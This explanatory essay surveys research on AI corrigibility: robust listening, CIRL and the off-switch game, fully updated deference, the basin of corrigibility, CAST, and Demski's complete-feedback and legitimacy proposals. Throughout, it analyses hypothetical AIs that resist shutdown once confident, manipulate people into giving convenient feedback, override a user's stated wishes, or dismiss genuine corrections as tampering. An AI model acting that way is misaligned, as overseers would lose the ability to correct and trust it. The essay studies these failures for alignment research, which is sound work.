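In February 2021, another contributor to the Alignment Forum proposed an approach with no literal layer. The system starts with several hypotheses about what a speaker's remarks mean, including remarks about meaning itself. It assumes that speakers are the authority on what they mean, so it favours hypotheses under which their statements about their own meaning are true. It scores each hypothesis this way, multiplies the score by the hypothesis's current probability, rescales the results, and then repeats the process on the same remarks.

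The post gives an example with two remarks and two hypotheses:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| First remark | 90% "It's cold", 10% nothing | 90% "It's raining", 10% nothing |
| Second remark | 80% "My descriptions of local conditions are always right", 20% nothing | 80% "They are right 60% of the time", 20% nothing |

The system gives cold weather a probability of 10% and rain 30%. The two hypotheses start at 50% each. B rises to 63% after one pass and 72% after two, and approaches certainty with further passes. B gains because rain is more likely than cold, and because a speaker who claims to be right only 60% of the time is easier to believe. The author defends this certainty only on the assumption that the two remarks are all the system will ever hear. If it expects to hear more, it has to repeat the calculation for each possible future and average the results.

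The author judged that the proposal achieves arbitrary reinterpretation, since even the theory of meaning can be revised. The author called robust listening "questionable" because it depends entirely on whether the starting probabilities are good enough.

Robust listening fails easily under this scoring rule. The rule treats a remark that means nothing as consistent with everything, so an added third hypothesis, that neither remark means anything, gets the maximum score of 1. On the first pass, A scores about 0.20 and B about 0.33. Even if the third hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million, it becomes more likely than A and B combined after about 14 passes, and its probability keeps rising. The system ends up ignoring the speaker without hearing anything new. A designer could exclude or penalise this hypothesis, but would then be deciding in advance how far the system may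 reinterpret people.

John Wentworth's communication prior, proposed under *Learning Normativity*, has the system assume that someone is trying to communicate, which rules out this kind of silence from the start. The system might escape its hard-coded model of communication by treating its own source code as another message, but Demski thought this would be very difficult.

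## The same problem in deference and corrigibility

A corrigible AI accepts correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, without resisting or manipulating people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes corrigible goals as goals that people can update "through proper channels", and explains why an AI might not have them. An agent is less likely to achieve almost any goal if somebody gives it a different one, so it has a reason to interfere with the change or hide whatever would make people want to make it. According to *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, researchers came to regard corrigibility as desirable, because they might not specify an AI's preferences correctly the first time, but also as unnatural.

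Robust listening requires only that feedback keep its effect. A system could refuse an order to delete a database and still meet this requirement, as long as people could argue it out of the refusal or retrain it. Demski's definition also leaves out manipulation. A system that talked people into giving it only convenient feedback, and then followed that feedback exactly, would still be listening, but it would not be corrigible.

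### Deferring because of uncertainty

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed building AIs that are unsure what people value, in the hope that such an AI would accept correction for its own reasons. In their standard model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains how this works in the off-switch game, where the robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

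Suppose the robot's plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 20. Acting without asking is worth −2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks first, the person stops the plan whenever it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot defers. But a robot that already knows the plan is good gains nothing by asking. If people mistakenly stop one good plan in ten, it expects 9 points from asking and 10 from acting.

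Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed this into a general objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He imagines an AI that considers three possible goals and believes that people know which is right. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and concludes that it chose wrongly. It now gives each of the other two goals a probability of 50%. Let the best result the AI could achieve be worth 100 under the right goal and nothing under the wrong one. With some further invented numbers, its options might look like this:

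| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two remaining goals | 55 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 100 |

The AI would choose shutdown over the compromise, even though people are less capable than it is. But it would rather keep learning than shut down. Once its best guess is more than 70% likely to be right, acting on that guess is worth more than 70 points, so it doesn't need to learn everything. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

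Making the AI believe that it cannot learn any more about the right goal would not fix the problem, as Arbital explains. The AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the right goal, in which case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it could never resolve some of its uncertainty, it would average over the possibilities and act as though it had a single fixed goal.

Ivan Vendrov replied that this is not a strong argument against the uncertainty approach. He assumes that people's true values are among the hypotheses the AI considers, since anyone who favours the approach would insist on that. Under this assumption, the AI refuses shutdown because it expects to serve those values better than people would. The refusal is good by people's own standards if the AI is right, and otherwise its beliefs are at fault, perhaps because developers selected it more for getting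 things done than for accuracy. Vendrov did not conclude that the approach works, and he was unsure whether it makes the original problem easier.

Christiano answered that many researchers want corrigibility because they don't expect to get value learning right. He argued that uncertainty about values doesn't solve this, since an AI that has seen all the evidence will act on whatever its learning procedure concluded. He saw some room for optimism because that point might be far off, or because an AI might learn narrower facts, such as that people want it to stay correctable, well enough to keep deferring. But in that case, he doubted that uncertainty about values would be solving the main problem.

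Vendrov and Christiano largely agree about how such an AI would behave. The objection matters if corrigibility is meant as a backup for failed value learning, because this backup stops working once the AI is confident, even if the AI is wrong.

For example, suppose an AI has become certain that you love vanilla, and you ask it for chocolate. It decides that you are biased against admitting to such plain tastes and brings you vanilla. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed in several scenarios that a programmer's error in the AI's set of possible goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for studying systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified part of the program works. A common alternative is to give the AI a wider range of hypotheses, but these would also include more theories about people's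 biases.

The dispute came up again in the comments on Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). One commenter argued that lasting deference is impossible for a rational system, because it will eventually notice that a person is confused or insincere. The commenter held that a good Bayesian stays correctable as long as people correct it for good reasons. If it sees evidence to which it had given a one-in-a-billion chance, it should suspect that its hypotheses are incomplete and look for new ones. Gillen replied that a system which stops accepting correction after enough updates was never corrigible in the intended sense.

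The commenter's safeguard depends on the AI being surprised. In the "stop" example, the system suspected that the person always objects, so it predicted every objection, and no number of objections would have made it look for a better theory. The same is true of the AI in the ice-cream example if it expects you to deny liking vanilla.

### The basin of corrigibility

Another hope is that an AI only has to be roughly corrigible at the start. Christiano argues, in a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, that agents generally prefer to build successors that share their preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of people's values will probably pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation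 to improve, so it helps correct its own faults. Many imperfect starting points therefore lead to the same place, as water runs to the bottom of a basin from any side.

People use this picture to argue that a corrigible AI will correct any drift and that a partly corrigible AI will help people make it fully corrigible. Partly corrigible AIs are the harder case, because the fault may be in whatever makes the AI accept repairs. A space probe that installs software by radio will accept almost any update, but if its operators accidentally upload software that doesn't work, it won't respond to any later signal.

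Demski's recursive quantilizers have to start inside the basin, because a generation that explains away corrections will tend to choose successors that do the same.

Gillen thinks the basin picture makes this kind of repair look easier than it is. He compares it to building a cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but then they will have little more to learn from the lake and will need a theory of waves, rust and human error to predict what will fail at sea. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

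In one of his examples of a fault that might not show up on the lake, an AI seeks the approval of an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As it learns more, it consults the overseer less and eventually stops. This is fully updated deference again, and tests of the early version would show nothing wrong. When tests do reveal bad behaviour, developers can train against it, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only the symptom. The AI can give only limited help, because even an honest AI would have to guess how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met.

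From this, Gillen concludes that step-by-step improvement is "near guaranteed to fail" at producing lasting corrigibility. He reached this estimate by imagining various designs for an intelligent machine and looking for faults that every test would miss. He admits that such a search could exaggerate the risk by turning up far-fetched faults, or understate it by missing real ones. His estimate concerns machines that nobody has built, and it depends heavily on how poorly developers understand what training does.

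A commenter asked why an AI could not notice an emerging problem and report it while the AI still wanted to help. People often stop endorsing a habit long before they give it up, and they tend to lose a religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted that some changes, including the imagined overseer's slow loss of authority, could be gradual enough for this, but he expected most to happen quickly once the AI turned its attention to them. Another commenter had become less hopeful about the basin and now expected little from it beyond some help from AIs that still believe they are aligned.

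### Making correction the only goal

Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, relied on the basin in a proposal called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). Earlier proposals gave an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and tried to make it corrigible as well, but the goal gave the AI reasons to resist shutdown. Under CAST, the AI's only goal is to empower the people in charge of it (its principal) without manipulating them. It protects itself only to remain useful to the principal, and a shutdown command immediately overrides this.

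Such an AI still has to work out what an instruction means and whether the principal has foreseen the consequences. But it is not supposed to conclude that the principal would be better off without control over it. CAST therefore limits arbitrary reinterpretation to secure robust listening, whereas Demski's criterion allows a system to revise even its idea of what correction is.

The ban on manipulation is harder to keep fixed. Gillen points out that the AI and its principal would design the next version together, which gives the AI a strong incentive to let the principal make certain mistakes. CAST relies on the AI's dislike of manipulation to prevent this, so the AI needs a sound concept of manipulation.

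A year after publishing the agenda, Harms announced a disastrous flaw in his mathematical definition of the AI's goal. The definition was meant to reward an AI for doing what a person's actions indicate, even if those actions don't match the person's real values. As a baseline, it subtracts a term for the case where actions and values do match, with the outcome scored by a randomly chosen set of values.

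Suppose there are two possible sets of values, both equally likely. An outcome is worth 1 under the values it serves and 0 under the other set. If the AI ruins everything, the outcome is worth −1 under both. An AI that always serves the values people's actions indicate gets an average score of 0.5. An AI that does so only when those values differ from the ones people hold, and ruins everything when they match, gets 1, because the definition subtracts a negative number. Since people usually act on their own values, the second AI would usually ruin everything.

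Harms considered removing the subtracted term, but without it an AI might gather power for itself whenever its instructions were unclear. He discarded the definition and kept it only as a warning. He also came to share Gillen's doubts about the basin. A small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change to the AI, perhaps even a different architecture, and a large change could take it out of the basin. He still considers CAST a better target than human values, but he thinks it almost certainly wiser not to build such an AI until people are better at alignment.

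In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi keeps the useful task but ranks it below deference. The AI has five separate goals: deference, keeping people's access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The goals are weighted so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that this makes the AI corrigible in the off-switch game, including versions where it sees only part of its surroundings. Because deference is a goal in itself, it does not fade as the AI learns what people value, but the AI still has to recognise what counts as deferring to them.

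### Complete feedback

In 2024, Demski returned to the problem with an idea he calls complete feedback, which is now in the same sequence as his 2020 agenda, *Pointing at Normativity*. He explains it using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims, including unproved mathematical ones. Logical induction works like a market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell shares in propositions, and the price of a share serves as the proposition's probability. Traders that bet well grow richer and have more influence on later prices.

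Feedback is complete if the person training the system can insert any trader into this market. A trader can bet for or against any proposition. It can also work out all of another trader's bets and place the opposite ones, so the trainer can oppose a way of thinking as well as a conclusion.

Reinforcement learning gives the trainer much less control, because the system learns only from rewards and what it observes. As Demski argued in 2020, rewards cannot count against the hypothesis that whatever people reward is good. If people catch the system in a flattering lie and punish it, the hypothesis implies only that a lie nobody catches would have been fine. Under complete feedback, the trainer can tell the system that the hypothesis is wrong.

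Demski calls this a simple, weak notion of corrigibility. He argues that it is necessary for safety "in some sense", because a system with incomplete feedback will always have bad hypotheses that people cannot rule out. It is not sufficient, because people still have to find those hypotheses, and a manipulative hypothesis with enough initial influence could steer the trainer into strengthening it. His agenda already required the system to generalise from the hypotheses that people reject, without exempting any layer from correction. In the comments under *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he explained why this is hard. The system would have to use its hypotheses to evaluate each other, so its trust in a hypothesis may depend on its existing trust in that same hypothesis. He found it quite unclear how such a system should update.

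Steven Byrnes objected that logical induction deals with beliefs, while corrigibility is about desires. He also thought it risky to edit a system while training constantly pushes it the other way. If a trainer inserts a trader that bets on the sky being green, the trader will lose its money and its influence. Byrnes did not have this worry about self-fulfilling predictions. A system that expects to stand up and does is correct, as is one that expects to stay seated and does, so feedback can favor either prediction without conflicting with the evidence.

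Demski replied that beliefs are a kind of decision, because people act on a system's predictions. That answers the complaint about desires better than the one about training. Even if people can insert any correction they like, a system doesn't listen robustly if later training can gradually undo it.

### Which feedback is legitimate?

A system of this kind accepts all past feedback, but it also has to decide what to make of feedback it expects in the future. Demski's later post *Legitimate Deliberation* starts with a system that trusts its future self completely, so that its current belief always equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have:

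P(now) = expected value of P(later)

Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's training will leave it 95% sure that it should have shut down today, and a 20% chance that training will leave it only 10% sure. Then today it should be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78% sure that it should shut down today. If people will predictably say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday, but if they will predictably say "shut down now" on Wednesday, it spends Tuesday preparing.

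Demski says that this solves the problem of fully updated deference "in a narrow sense". The system has no reason to resist people once it has learned what they will say, because it already acts on that. But it trusts all future feedback, however that feedback comes about, so if it can manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, it may well do so. Demski concludes that in practice it is not corrigible at all.

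His remedy is to train the system to trust only legitimate feedback, meaning feedback it did not get by manipulating people or taking over the channel they use to give it. The system would then have little reason to trick people into praising it, since it would not trust the praise. This raises a question he had left open for complete feedback. Can a system treat manipulated feedback as corrupt without gaining a motive to modify itself to ignore feedback it wrongly considers corrupt?

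This is the same conflict between robust listening and arbitrary reinterpretation. Calling feedback corrupt is a way of interpreting it, and a system that is free to do so can dismiss a genuine correction as tampering. A system that is never allowed to call feedback corrupt avoids this mistake but has a reason to manipulate people.

Even if a system judges legitimacy fairly accurately, most of the feedback it dismisses could be genuine. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 corrections are corrupt, and the system detects 9 of them but also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 990. It then rejects about 59 corrections, of which about 50 are genuine. People can repair these mistakes by correcting the system again, unless it has already modified itself to shut such corrections out.

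Demski proposes keeping the world inside what he calls an "envelope of legitimacy", the set of situations in which feedback remains trustworthy. People and the system would work together to stay well within it, and the system would have to expect, correctly, that nearly all of its feedback will be legitimate. It would then accept shutdown and other changes unless it saw real signs of illegitimacy. He hopes that suitable mathematical guarantees could make the system cautious when different ideas of legitimacy give different answers. This caution would help when the system is unsure whether feedback is legitimate, but less when it is confident and wrong.

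He does not expect a simple definition of legitimacy. His long list of possible signs includes valid logic, reasoning that nobody steered toward a particular conclusion, and the chance for people to object. He warns that ruling out many kinds of manipulation but missing a few could easily be catastrophic. A commenter added that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, so slightly different starting points could lead to different results.

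People would have to teach the system a rough idea of legitimacy and improve it over time, so Demski again relies on a basin argument, in which roughly legitimate systems become more legitimate. A project description on MATS's page about Demski calls existing basin-of-corrigibility arguments "still highly informal". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) begins work on a more formal basis, sketching conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time. A full argument for legitimacy would have to cover a system that people keep retraining and that helps to judge which retraining counts as legitimate.
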